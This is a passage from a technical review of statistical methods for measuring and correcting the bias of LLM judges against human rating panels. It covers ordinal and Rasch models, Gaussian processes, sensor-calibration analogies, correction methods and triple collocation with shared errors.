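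Morandi also recommends an alarm when β may have fallen below 0.3, to detect a judge that no longer follows human ratings. A judge that exaggerates differences can also trigger this alarm. For example, a judge with a slope of 2.8 (the figure from Asjad's code ratings) and a reliability of 0.80 would have a β of 0.29, even though it would correlate with the panel as well as judge A does. An alarm based on the correlation itself would work better. This problem doesn't affect Morandi's correction, which uses β to predict human scores.

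### Scales with a top and a bottom

So far we have assumed that scores can take any value. Real scales have a lowest and a highest score, and most allow only whole numbers. Ordinal models handle both limits by assuming a hidden continuous scale, divided into scores by boundaries.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use an ordered-logistic model of this kind to compare LLM graders with people. If φ is an answer's position on the hidden scale for a particular grader, and c(k) is the boundary between score k and the next score up, then

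log-odds of scoring above k = φ − c(k).

A harsh grader's φ is lower by the same amount for every answer, and all graders share the same boundaries. φ is measured in hidden units, not points, so Dubois and colleagues advise simulating scores from the fitted model to see how a shift in φ changes them. The table shows the results for a grader one hidden unit harsher than the reference, using the ten boundaries from their worked example, which uses simulated data.

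| Reference grader's expected score | Harsher grader's expected score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.23 | −0.31 |
| 4.47 | 3.65 | −0.81 |
| 6.52 | 5.87 | −0.65 |
| 8.76 | 7.99 | −0.77 |
| 9.73 | 9.37 | −0.36 |

A constant shift on the hidden scale becomes a bias in points that changes with the level. The bias shrinks near both ends, where the harsher grader has little room to differ, and varies a little in the middle because the boundaries are unevenly spaced. As a result, a grader who treats weak and strong work the same way can still seem to change with the level. If most items are weak, the grader will seem to become harsher as the work improves, which an analyst might call compression. The grader will seem to become less harsh if most items are excellent.

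Psychometricians usually reach for the many-facet Rasch model, which works in a similar way. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries that several graders rate on several criteria:

log(probability of score c + 1 / probability of score c) = quality − grader's severity − criterion's severity − threshold(c)

That paper fits human and LLM raters separately, so the two sets of severities have no common zero. To measure a judge's bias relative to the panel, the analyst has to fit all the raters together and fix the panel's average severity at zero. Sunkavalli did something close to this, using the pooled human score as the origin. The judges' severities ran from −0.38 to +2.34 on the hidden scale, which corresponded to raw average differences of +30 to −189 points. Both extremes work out to about 80 points per unit, so the Rasch model added little to plain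 subtraction for estimating average severity.

### Letting graders differ in slope

Both models assume that a grader's severity is the same for every item on the hidden scale. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds that the standard Rasch version assumes all raters are equally consistent, and that "generalized" versions drop this assumption. Some researchers keep the assumption on principle. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that in the Rasch tradition the data must fit the model, because only then do comparisons between raters hold for every item. Researchers in that tradition flag a judge with its own slope as a misfit, so an analyst who wants to estimate the slope needs a model with more terms.

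The first of Dubois and colleagues' models compares overall distributions and has no term for the individual answer. A bias curve requires a level T for each item, inferred from the separate human ratings as well as the judge's score. (Putting the panel's mean score in its place would bring back the flattening that ordinary regression suffers from.) Each grader g then gets a multiplier a(g) and, if the data allow, its own boundaries:

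log-odds of scoring above k = a(g) × T − c(g, k)

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) includes such a multiplier for LLM judges that choose between two answers. The multiplier measures how strongly a judge responds to the judges' consensus, so it would not reveal compression that all the judges share.

The logistic model fixes the amount of noise on the hidden scale, so a(g) is in effect the grader's slope divided by the size of its noise. A small multiplier can therefore come from compression (a low slope), from large noise, or from both. Judge B and the noisier judge from the first section (slope 1, error variance 2.78) have the same multiplier, just as they have the same correlation with the panel.

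The two judges differ in where the boundaries between their scores lie. Suppose that both round to whole numbers and that the noisier one has an offset of zero. Judge B has a 50% chance of giving at least a 5 to an item at level 5.0, and a 50% chance of giving at least a 6 to an item at level 6.67. For the noisier judge, the same boundaries lie at 4.5 and 5.5. Judge B's boundaries are farther apart, at 1.67 levels (1/0.6), because it compresses its scores.

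Estimating separate boundaries for each grader takes many anchors. A ten-point scale has nine boundaries per grader, and 100 anchors leave about ten items per score on average and far fewer at the ends. With only one human score at the lowest level, as on the ELLIPSE essays, an analyst can learn almost nothing about where the raters' lowest boundary lies. A compromise that needs less data is to share the boundaries and give each grader a shift, a slope and a noise level. If few anchors lie near either end, a straight line in points will usually work as well and is easier to explain.

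## Fitting a curved bias, and what Gaussian processes add

A straight line can approximate a curved bias well, but only over the range of levels that the anchor items cover. The curved grader from the first section has an expected score of T − 0.05(T − 2)². With the levels of the running example, the best-fitting line stays within 0.25 points of this grader's true bias between levels 2 and 8, but at level 10 it understates the grader's harshness by more than a point.

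Bends are also harder to detect than slopes. Random error in the panel's scores shrinks a slope to 0.80 of its true size, which is the panel's reliability, and a bend to 0.64, the square of the reliability. An analyst would detect this grader's bend about half the time with 100 anchors and almost always with 400.

An analyst who suspects a curve must decide what shapes to allow. Adding a squared term to the line allows only one kind of bend, while a Gaussian process allows any smooth curve.

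### What a Gaussian process is

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. The analyst chooses how far the curve's values tend to lie from their average and how quickly they change. The values at any set of points then have a joint normal distribution, in which values at nearby points are strongly correlated. Measuring some points makes curves that pass close to the measurements more probable. This gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at every point, including points with no data.

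A common choice for the covariance between the values at levels s and t is

k(s, t) = v × exp(−(s − t)² / 2ℓ²).

Here v is the prior variance, which sets the typical size of the curve's values, and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the curve can change. With a length-scale of 2, the curve's values at two points have a correlation of 0.88 if the points are one level apart, 0.32 if three levels apart and 0.01 if six levels apart.

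### Eight satellites and one reference

The satellite study mentioned in the first section uses a Gaussian process for a different purpose. CYGNSS is a fleet of eight small satellites, each with a starboard and a port antenna, that infer wind speed at the ocean surface from reflected navigation signals. Bekerman and Guinness wanted to know whether the satellites were biased relative to one another, but some pairs, such as satellites 1 and 4, never measure nearby places at the same time. So they compared each satellite with Jason-3, which measures wind with a radar altimeter and comes reasonably close to all eight. They preferred Jason-3 to buoys and weather forecasts because, like CYGNSS, it takes snapshots of the wind, while hourly averages and forecasts can be too smooth.

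Even Jason-3 rarely measured the same place at the same moment as a CYGNSS satellite. Part of any difference between two readings could therefore come from a real difference in the wind. The model separates the two:

wind reading = broad pattern + sensor's offset + local wind anomaly + random error.

The broad pattern is a straight line in time plus a cubic curve in latitude. The local anomaly is a Gaussian process over place and time, so readings close together in both have similar anomalies. The model estimates from the data how quickly this similarity fades. A Jason-3 reading taken some distance away and an hour earlier can still help estimate a satellite's offset, but it counts for less than a closer one.

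As with judges and a panel, the model can estimate only differences between offsets, such as a CYGNSS antenna's offset minus Jason-3's.

Bekerman and Guinness used 49 weeks of data from September 2019 to September 2020 and fitted the model separately for each satellite and week, making 392 fits. Each fit used 20,000 randomly chosen readings from that CYGNSS satellite and 20,000 from Jason-3. Five satellites (1, 2, 3, 5 and 6) read lower than Jason-3 in every week and on both antennas. The other three read higher in some weeks and lower in others. Satellite 1 had the largest average biases, −0.83 metres per second for its starboard antenna and −0.94 for its port antenna. The largest gap between two CYGNSS sensors was 1.11 metres per second, between satellite 4's starboard antenna and satellite 1's port antenna.

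The two antennas on the same satellite agreed much better, differing by at most 0.25 metres per second on average. Each antenna's estimated bias varied by roughly 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second from week to week, but Bekerman and Guinness point out that this could be estimation error rather than real drift. The random part of the difference between two sensors at the same place and time had a standard deviation of about 0.75 metres per second.

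They checked these results with a simpler method. They divided each week into two-hour windows, took the closest pair of CYGNSS and Jason-3 readings in each window, and dropped pairs more than 25 kilometres apart. Averaging the paired differences gave similar results, with the same five satellites mostly reading low, but the weekly averages varied more. The model's estimates for satellites 1 and 4 barely overlapped, while their weekly averages overlapped substantially. The model is more precise because it uses many readings that the matching discards. It also avoids an arbitrary rule about which readings are close enough to compare.

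Earlier studies found that CYGNSS reads too high in light winds and too low in strong ones. Bekerman and Guinness warn that regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the bias were constant. They saw the same pattern when they plotted the matched differences against the average of the two readings, but they treat it cautiously because the two instruments may not be equally accurate. They suggest using a third wind measurement as the baseline, which would work like the split-panel check.

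They also propose, but do not fit, an extended model in which each sensor has its own slope:

wind reading = broad pattern + offset + slope × local wind anomaly + random error.

The data cannot determine the scale of the slopes, because doubling every slope and halving every anomaly would leave the predicted readings unchanged. Setting Jason-3's slope to 1 would fix the scale, and the other slopes would then be relative to Jason-3's. In this model, the slope multiplies only the local anomaly. If a satellite compressed all differences in wind speed, including the broad differences between latitudes, the slope would need to multiply the broad pattern too.

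### Why judges need the process less

A judge and a panel can score the same essay, so the essay's level cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Unlike with the satellites, where a Gaussian process had to estimate the wind between readings, there are no missing values to fill in.

An analyst could fill in missing levels by assuming that similar texts have similar levels, which might help if the judge and the panel had scored different items. But two essays on the same topic can use much the same vocabulary and differ greatly in quality, so text similarity is probably a much weaker guide to level than distance is to wind speed.

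If the levels are instead independent from item to item, the extended satellite model becomes the straight-line model:

expected score = m + a + b(T − m),

where m is the average level, a is the grader's average bias and b is its slope, with the panel's slope fixed at 1. For judge B, m is 5, a is −0.5 and b is 0.6, which gives 1.5 + 0.6T as before.

Independent levels also remove a source of information about noise. Wind changes gradually, so if one satellite's readings vary sharply over a short distance, most of that variation must be random error. Neighbouring essays can differ sharply in their true levels, so differences between their scores don't show how large the random error is. Bekerman and Guinness also assume that all sensors have the same error variance. With independent levels and one panel score per item, that assumption would turn their extended model into Deming regression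 with a ratio of 1. As before, a second human rating for each item supplies the missing information about noise.

For judges, a Gaussian process is more useful for modelling the bias itself, either as a curve over score levels or as a drift over time.

### A worked bias curve

Suppose that an analyst has ten anchor items at level 8 and somehow knows that this is their level. Judge B's average paired difference on them is −1.7. A single difference has error variance 2, so the average of ten has variance 0.2. Before seeing the data, the analyst assumes that the bias curve has mean 0, variance 1 and length-scale 2. The estimated bias at level t is then

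k(t, 8) / (1 + 0.2) × (−1.7),

and its variance is 1 − k(t, 8)² / 1.2.

| Level | Correlation with the bias at level 8 | Estimated bias | Standard deviation | Judge B's true bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 1.00 | +0.7 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.46 | 0.96 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.42 | 0.41 | −1.7 |
| 9.5 | 0.75 | −1.07 | 0.72 | −2.3 |

The estimate at level 8 is −1.42, a weighted average of the observed bias of −1.7 (weight 0.83) and the prior mean of zero (weight 0.17). This pull towards zero limits the effect of a few noisy items, and it weakens as the data grow. With 40 items, the estimate would be −1.62.

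The pull does more harm at levels without anchors. Judge B becomes harsher above level 8, but its estimated bias shrinks from −1.42 at level 8 to −1.07 at level 9.5, because the estimate returns to the prior mean away from the data. Anchors at lower levels hardly help. If the analyst adds ten items at level 2 and ten at level 5, with average differences of +0.7 and −0.5, the three averages lie exactly on a straight line that reaches −2.3 at level 9.5, but the process still estimates −1.05 there.

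The remedy is to add a straight line to the model and use the Gaussian process only for departures from it. With the same 30 items and no strong prior assumptions about the line, the estimate at level 9.5 becomes −2.3. Its standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 1.03 because the analyst no longer assumes the bias is probably close to zero.

However, the split between the line and the departures from it is uncertain. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, warns that a few observations cannot distinguish a scale factor from a discrepancy function. Similarly, a slightly steeper line would give almost the same bias curve if the departures tilted the opposite way. Analysts should report the total curve and its uncertainty, not the slope of the line alone.

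### When the level is only a noisy score

The analyst in the worked case knew that the ten items were at level 8, but in practice an analyst has only panel scores. An ordinary Gaussian process with those scores on its horizontal axis treats them as exact.

As the second section showed, Judge A's average difference on items that the panel scored 8 is −1.6, although its true bias is −1. If the analyst fits the same Gaussian process to 200 such items, the estimate is −1.59 with a standard deviation of 0.09, which puts it more than six standard deviations from the true value. With anchors across the whole scale, the Gaussian process would reproduce the false slope found earlier, because a flexible curve can follow that slope as well as a line can.

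A better model treats each item's level as unknown and estimates it together with the bias curves. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2013), in *Learning from Multiple Observers with Unknown Expertise*, built such a model for people or sensors that give numerical responses. An item's true value is a Gaussian process over its measured features, and each observer's response is another Gaussian process over the true value and, if necessary, those features. Each observer's covariance includes a constant, a straight-line term and a smooth curve, which avoids the pull towards zero described above.

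Four changes would adapt this model to LLM judges. The model would include the panel's raters separately and set their expected scores equal to the item's level, which fixes the scale of the curves. The levels could be independent of the text's features. Each grader would have its own error variance. The analyst would average over each item's possible levels, because the original method uses only the most probable set of levels and curves and so understates the uncertainty.

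This flexibility can make fitting harder. Xiao and colleagues warn that the fit can settle on a poor solution in which the true values hardly vary and the observers' curves are very complicated. They avoid this by fitting straight-line observers first and starting the curved fit from the result.

Their formula for the straight-line version also contains a mistake. It multiplies separate probabilities for each observer's responses, as if each observer had judged a different set of true values. This discards the covariance between observers, which an analyst needs to separate slope from noise, and makes slopes of 1 and −1 equally likely. The formula should use the joint distribution of all the scores.

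In their experiments, the models recovered the true values better than averaging the observers did, but the observers were simulated even when the underlying data were real. One test had 30 training items and four observers, each of which distorted the true values with a random increasing curve.

The noisy-level problem disappears if the analyst only wants to predict the panel's score from the judge's. The horizontal axis then shows the judge's score, which the analyst will have for each new item, so an ordinary Gaussian process can fit the relationship without correction.

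### Bias that drifts over time

A Gaussian process can also describe how a bias changes from week to week. *Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (Smith, Ross and colleagues, 2022) uses one for cheap air pollution sensors in Kampala, Uganda. Dust and humidity change these sensors' readings over time, and the city has few accurate instruments to compare them with. Motorcycle taxis carry some of the sensors around the city and park beside the fixed ones, which allows indirect comparisons between sensors that are never side by side.

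The model treats each sensor's correction, such as a multiplier, as a Gaussian process over time. When two sensors meet, they measure the same air, and the model averages over all possible values of the true pollution. It does not predict pollution across the city. Smith and colleagues first tried to model the pollution and the corrections together, but the calculations were unreliable. Their final model is closer to grading, because each meeting is like one item that two graders have scored.

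They tested it by multiplying one accurate instrument's readings by a factor that rose from 1.0 to 1.83 over 69 days, then trying to recover that factor through the network from another accurate instrument. Without correction, the average error was 12.7 micrograms per cubic metre. An older method that passes corrections along a single chain of sensors reduced it to 8.7, and the Gaussian process model reduced it to 5.5. The benefit depends on drift, so on a real cheap sensor that drifted little, the model only reduced the error from 15.08 to 14.87.

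The same method can handle categories. Smith and colleagues applied it to 93 videos of bumblebees that five amateurs and a neural network had labelled by species, with an expert as the reference. The model identified 84 per cent correctly, compared with 82 per cent for a vote that gave more weight to better labellers, a difference of about two videos. They had to assume that each labeller's skill stayed constant, because nobody had recorded the order of the labels.

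An LLM judge's bias usually changes when the provider replaces the model, so it probably shouldn't be treated as gradual drift. A smooth curve would spread the sudden jump over the weeks before and after it, so it is better to fit each version separately. Smith and colleagues did something similar for one sensor, using separate curves before and after the COVID-19 lockdown of March 2020. A smooth process may suit the human panel better, since raters can gradually become stricter or more tired. To detect gradual changes in the raters, the analyst needs a judge whose version and prompt stay fixed, or old items that the raters score again.

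A network also cannot reveal an error that all its cheap sensors share. If they all underestimate the smoke from burning tyres, their readings will agree wherever people burn tyres, and only an accurate instrument placed there would expose the error. Similarly, if several LLM judges all overrate confident answers, their scores cannot be used to correct one another.

### Related models for LLMs

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a Gaussian process model of an LLM judge's bias. The closest published method concerns laboratory experiments. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, ask an LLM to predict how well a chemical recipe will work and then run real experiments on some of the recipes. Their model is

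experimental result = ρ × LLM's prediction + discrepancy,

where ρ is a single multiplier and the discrepancy is a Gaussian process over the ingredients and conditions. It can therefore show which kinds of recipe the LLM misjudges. Whether the LLM understates the difference between good and bad recipes in general depends mostly on ρ. Chen and colleagues estimate ρ by ordinary least squares, so noise in the LLM's predictions will shrink it, and it is not a direct measure of compression.

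They run a real experiment when the discrepancy accounts for more than a set share of the total uncertainty about a recipe, and otherwise rely on the LLM. An analyst could similarly send the panel the items for which the judge's bias is most uncertain. In the worked case, that would mean collecting more anchors near level 2 before adding any at level 8.

Geophysicists have gone further in separating the errors of several sources. *Calibration of imperfect mathematical models by multiple sources of data* (Gu and Anderson, 2018) uses satellite radar images of ground movement at Kīlauea, a volcano in Hawaii. Moisture in the air distorts each image differently, and the physical model of the volcano is also imperfect, so the paper uses one Gaussian process for the model's error, which affects all the images, and a separate one for each image's own bias. For judges, this would mean one curve for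 the bias they all share and another for each judge's departure from it.

Gu and Anderson show that using an ordinary Gaussian process for the shared error can lead to wrong estimates of the physical model's parameters even with unlimited data, because the process can fit variation that the physical model should explain. They reduce the problem by giving more prior probability to small discrepancies. *RobustCalibration* (Gu, 2022) provides software for both versions, but the software treats positions on the horizontal axis as known, so it cannot fit a bias curve over unknown levels without modification. There is also no physical model of how good an essay is, so only the panel can separate the judges' shared bias from the level.

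Other recent models of LLM judges have different purposes. *BayesJudge* (2026) models choices between two answers, not scores. It estimates how often each human rater confuses one verdict with another, and how strongly each LLM judge favours an answer because of its position. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to predict from a text's length, readability and topic whether a judge's score will be close to a human expert's. These predictions can help to choose a judge for each text, but they do not show whether an unreliable judge is too harsh or too lenient.

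### Isotonic regression, equipercentile mapping and flows

Isotonic regression is one of the simpler ways to fit a curve for correcting scores. It assumes only that the average human score never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose that items with judge scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 have average panel scores of 4.1, 5.6, 5.2 and 6.9, with equally many items in each group. The fall from 5.6 to 5.2 violates this assumption, so the method replaces both values with their average, 5.4. The corrected scores are then 4.1, 5.4, 5.4 and 6.9.

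The method needs no length-scale and never reverses the judge's order, although it can create ties. It is weakest at the ends of the scale, where a correction may depend on two or three items and often no neighbouring group breaks the rule and triggers a merger.

Equipercentile mapping matches the judge's score distribution to the panel's. If a 6 is higher than 80 per cent of the judge's scores, the method replaces it with the panel score that is higher than 80 per cent of the panel's scores. It does not use the pairing of judge and panel scores for the same item.

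Equipercentile mapping keeps the items in order, so it cannot give a high corrected score to an item that the judge scored low, although Morandi warns that it could. The main problem is that it spreads the corrected scores as widely as the panel's, even when the judge can barely distinguish good work from bad. For example, if judge B gives an item 6.3, the best prediction of the panel's score is 6.8, but equipercentile mapping gives 7.6. Even if a judge's scores were pure noise, the corrected scores would cover the panel's full range. That range is also wider than the range of the true levels, because it includes the panel's random error.

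A more elaborate method, the normalizing flow, uses a neural network to move each score gradually to its corrected value. Researchers often train flows to turn one distribution into another, but Morandi trains the network to minimize the squared difference between each corrected score and the item's reference score. Trained this way, the flow estimates the average reference score for each judge score, as isotonic regression does, but with a smooth curve and thousands of parameters.

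### Which correction works best

In an exploratory comparison, Sunkavalli tested an offset, a straight line and equipercentile mapping on the Portuguese essays. For each judge, Sunkavalli chose anchor essays at random, fitted the corrections to them and applied the corrections to 400 other essays, repeating this 200 times. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score, averaged over the judges. The last two columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000.

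| Correction with 100 anchors | Error (points) | Passed by the human score, failed by the judge | Failed by the human score, passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Straight line | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Removing the average bias gives most of the improvement and requires few anchors. With only ten, the offset reduced the error to 167. The line did slightly better than the offset, but Sunkavalli could not clearly distinguish the two at these anchor-set sizes.

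Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile mapping to overfitting. A simpler explanation is that matching the two distributions gives a larger error than the best line, even with unlimited anchors. If the human scores have standard deviation s and the judge's correlation with them is r, the error is s√(1 − r²) for the line and about s√(2(1 − r)) for the mapping. With s at about 180 points and the judges' average r of 0.515, the formulas give 154 and 177 points. These match the observed errors almost exactly, so more anchors would hardly help.

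Sunkavalli calls the line "linear equating", which usually means matching the mean and the standard deviation. By the same calculation, that would also have given an error of about 177, so the line was presumably a regression of the human score on the judge's.

The one advantage of equipercentile mapping is that it passes about as many essays as the human scores do, because it matches the distributions. Nova Lite's wrong passes and wrong fails are therefore equally common, whereas the line and the offset passed too many essays. But equipercentile mapping misclassified 28 per cent of the essays, compared with 26 per cent for the other two. It is a reasonable way to reproduce the overall distribution of human scores, but it corrects individual scores poorly.

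The errors also include noise in the human scores, which no correction can remove. If the scores from the essay websites are as reliable as a single trained rater's scores on the English essays, their random error has a standard deviation of roughly 85 to 110 points, so even a perfect judge would show an error of that size.

Morandi compared a straight line with a flow, using 1,700 AI-written answers from the public UltraFeedback collection. The reference was an average of four GPT-4 ratings, not a human panel. The judge was the artificial one from the previous section, which is harsher than GPT-4 and has a deliberate curve in its formula. Morandi kept 200 answers for testing. The last column shows how much the distribution of corrected scores differs from the reference distribution, where 0 is a perfect match.

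| Correction | Anchors | Average absolute error | Correlation with reference | Mismatch between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The line had stopped improving by 100 anchors, because a straight line cannot fit a curve however much data it has. With 1,500 anchors, the flow's average error was 11 per cent lower than the line's. Since Morandi built a curve into the judge, this shows that a flow can find a curved bias, but not that real judges have one.

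Morandi concludes that the line is the better choice with 100 anchors, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper describes the line as winning or tying on average error, yet the flow's error was lower, 0.340 against 0.356. The line appeared to match the distribution better, with a mismatch of 0.031 against the flow's 0.058. But when Morandi repeated the experiment for the line with 50 random draws, its average mismatch with 100 anchors was 0.060. The 0.031 in the table therefore came from a lucky draw, and the flow's single result is about as good as the line's average. Morandi did not repeat the experiment for the flow, so it is unclear which method is usually better with 100 anchors.

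A flow may also be more complicated than necessary. Morandi says the conclusions depend on allowing a nonlinear correction, not on the kind of network. Isotonic regression or a Gaussian process could probably find the same curve, and the Gaussian process would show where the curve is uncertain.

With around 100 anchors, a straight line is a sensible default because it removes most of the correctable error and an analyst can check the fit by plotting the remaining errors. If those errors clearly curve, the analyst can add a Gaussian process to the line. The correction then follows the curve where anchors are plentiful and stays close to the line where they are scarce. Neither comparison included a Gaussian process, and only Sunkavalli's used real judges, so it is still unknown how much this would improve a real LLM judge's scores.

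## When the panel's own errors are unknown

The earlier corrections for panel noise work only if the raters' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judge's. But two raters with the same training may both overrate the same essay, and an LLM judge that learned from human writing may overrate it too. An analyst with one panel and one judge can't tell from the scores whether this has happened. A second judge can help only if its errors are independent of the first judge's, and there is good evidence that LLM judges' errors are correlated.

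### Three kinds of panel error

*Independent random error* affects one rater's score for one item, as when a tired rater misreads a paragraph. Its effect on the panel's average score shrinks as the panel grows. Second ratings of the same items show how large the error is, because it makes raters who use the scale in the same way give different scores.

*Shared item error* moves all the raters' scores for an item in the same direction. For example, both raters may have heard the same advice about off-topic essays at a training session. If every rater of the panel's kind would react to the item the same way, that reaction is part of the item's level, as defined in the first section. It is an error only if it comes from something specific to these raters, or if the analyst cares about some other standard.

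*Panel-wide bias* follows the same rule on every item. For example, the whole panel may score every item a point too low, or may score weak and strong work too close together.

| Kind of error | Do more raters of the same kind reduce it? | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random error | Yes | Second ratings of the same items |
| Shared item error | No | Graders who don't share its cause, or an experiment that removes the cause |
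| Panel-wide bias | No | Scores from outside the panel, such as known answers or a more expert panel |

Shared item error makes a panel look more accurate than it is. In the running example, suppose half of each rater's error variance of 2 is shared. The correlation between the raters rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The error variance of their mean also rises, from 1 to 1.5, but an analyst who estimated it from second ratings would get 0.5. Using ten raters instead of two would reduce the true error variance of the mean only to 1.1.

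Shared item error also distorts the split-panel estimate of judge B's slope, which is 2.4/4 = 0.60 when the raters' errors are independent. A shared error of variance 1 raises the raters' covariance from 4 to 5, and the estimate falls to 2.4/5 = 0.48. If the same error moves judge B's score as much as the raters' scores, the judge's covariance with each rater also rises by 1, and the estimate becomes 3.4/5 = 0.68. The analyst may therefore overstate or understate the compression, depending on how strongly the judge responds to the shared error. If the judge's response is exactly 0.6 times as strong as the raters', the estimate stays at 0.60, because the judge responds to the error as it does to a real difference in level.

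An analyst who suspects a particular cause of shared error among raters can test for it. If the scores of raters who trained together have a covariance of 5 and the scores of raters who trained separately have a covariance of 4, the shared training probably accounts for the difference. This comparison needs at least three raters, and it can't reveal an error that both training groups share.

Finding a panel-wide bias requires a better standard for at least some of the items. If a more expert panel, with the same error variance as the first, scored 50 of the anchor items, the average difference between the panels would have a standard error of 0.20, which is small enough to detect a one-point bias.

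### Estimating errors from three graders

Many collections have only one human score per item. Weather scientists faced a similar problem with wind measurements. Stoffelen (1998), in *Scatterometry*, showed that an analyst cannot calibrate two noisy instruments against each other without knowing the error of at least one. With three instruments, the analyst can estimate the errors and the calibration together. This method, called triple collocation, uses three measurements from about the same place and time.

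McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014), in *Extended triple collocation*, start from the straight-line model. If the errors are independent of one another and of the level, the covariance between two graders is

cov(1, 2) = β₁ × β₂ × V(T),

where β₁ and β₂ are their slopes and V(T) is the variance of the levels. Three graders have three variances and three covariances, which makes six known numbers. There are seven unknowns: three slopes, three error variances and V(T). Setting the reference's slope to 1 removes one unknown, and the rest follow. For the panel's mean score P and judges A and B,

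slope of B = cov(A, B) / cov(A, P) = 2.4/4 = 0.60

V(T) = cov(P, A) × cov(P, B) / cov(A, B) = 4 × 2.4/2.4 = 4

panel's error variance = V(P) − V(T) = 5 − 4 = 1.

All three answers are correct. The slope formula is the split-panel ratio with judge A in place of rater 1, so it works with a single human score per item. If one rater scores 200 items, judge B's slope has a standard error of about 0.05. If two raters score the same 100 items, which also takes 200 ratings, the standard error is 0.07. An extra judge therefore seems to be a cheap substitute for a second human rating.

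The estimate of the panel's error variance is less precise than one from second ratings. With 100 items, its standard error is about 0.29, compared with 0.14. McColl and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 500 triplets, more than most anchor sets contain.

An extension of the method uses the same covariances to estimate how well each grader's scores correlate with the unobserved true scores. The square of this correlation is the grader's reliability. Changing the reference changes the estimated offsets and slopes but not the error variances or reliabilities.

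Stoffelen applied triple collocation to ocean winds in March 1995, using buoys, a satellite radar that infers wind from the roughness of the sea, and a weather forecast model. The 40,091 triplets were based on 1,465 separate buoy measurements. With the buoys as the reference, the satellite's winds were about 4 per cent too low and the forecast's about 6 per cent too high.

The buoys were also the noisiest source, mainly because a buoy measures the wind at one point, while the forecast describes a wide area. For the wind along the satellite's track, the errors had standard deviations of 2.02 metres per second for the buoys, 1.89 for the satellite and 1.11 for the forecast. The buoys could still serve as the reference, since a reference only has to fix the scale. A noisy human panel can also fix the scale for LLM judges, if the analyst allows for the panel's noise.

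### When the judges share errors

The method is much less safe with two LLM judges, because it attributes all of their agreement to the level. The table shows the effect of a positive covariance between the judges' errors in the running example. Each error variance is 1, so the covariance equals the correlation.

| Estimate | Independent errors (correct values) | Error covariance 0.5 | Error covariance 0.8 |
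|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's error variance | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| Slope of judge A | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Slope of judge B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Error variance of judge A | 1.00 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Error variance of judge B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

With a covariance of 0.8, the method estimates the panel's error at twice its true size and detects only half of judge B's compression. The panel's estimated reliability falls to 0.60 and judge B's rises to 0.79, so judge B appears more reliable than the people it imitates, and an analyst could easily publish this as a finding.

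A variance can't be negative, so the estimate of −0.33 for judge A is a sign that something is wrong. But the estimate turns negative only when the covariance exceeds 0.6. Even at 0.8, its standard error is about 0.19 with 100 items, so an analyst might attribute the negative value to chance.

Stoffelen's instruments shared some error too, because buoys and satellites both pick up small gusts that the forecast model is too coarse to represent. Stoffelen subtracted an estimate of this shared variance, 0.75 square metres per second squared, from the covariance between the buoys and the satellite. Raising the estimate from 0.50 to 1.00 changed the forecast's scaling factor by only 0.01 or 0.02, because the shared error was only about 3 per cent of the variance of the true wind. In the running example, the shared error has a covariance of 0.8, which is 20 per cent of the variance of the levels.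 Subtracting it from the covariance between the judges would restore judge B's slope to 0.60, but the analyst would need a separate estimate of the 0.8.

Replacing one of the instruments partly checks the method's assumptions. McColl and colleagues repeated their analysis with three different satellite products. The buoys' estimated error should have been the same each time, but it varied slightly more than chance would explain, which suggests that some assumption was wrong. An analyst could similarly repeat the calculation with different pairs of judges and see whether the panel's estimated error changes. However, if all the judges have similar slopes and share errors to the same degree, the estimates will agree even though they are all wrong.

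Curved bias is a smaller problem. *The Impact of Quadratic Nonlinear Relations between Soil Moisture Products* (2016) extends triple collocation to instruments whose readings follow a quadratic curve. In its simulations, ignoring the curve could bias the error estimates in either direction. With real soil-moisture data from the United States, the linear and quadratic estimates of one satellite's error mostly differed by less than 10 per cent. In the running example, the curvature of the first section's curved grader would add only 0.08 to its apparent error variance.

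A systematic error that depends on something other than the score level is harder to handle. Zwieback and colleagues (2018) point out that triple collocation can't directly distinguish varying systematic errors from random noise. If a judge overrates long essays, for example, the method counts this as random error. If both judges overrate them, the errors are shared and the estimates are wrong in the way the table shows.

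An analyst with two raters and two judges can compare the split-panel and three-grader estimates of judge B's slope, because different kinds of shared error distort the two estimates.

| Graders that share an error | Split-panel slope | Three-grader slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The two raters (variance 1) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| The two judges (covariance 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The raters share one error and the judges another | 0.48 | 0.80 |
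| All four share one error (variance 1) | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If the judges' errors are unrelated to the raters', the split-panel slope can only be too low and the three-grader slope can only be too high (leaving aside sampling error and negative correlations), so the true slope lies between them. The analyst can use this range without knowing which pair shares an error. But when one error affects all four graders, the two estimates agree exactly and are both wrong. A gap between the estimates is therefore evidence of shared error, but agreement doesn't rule it out.

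### How strongly judges' errors are correlated

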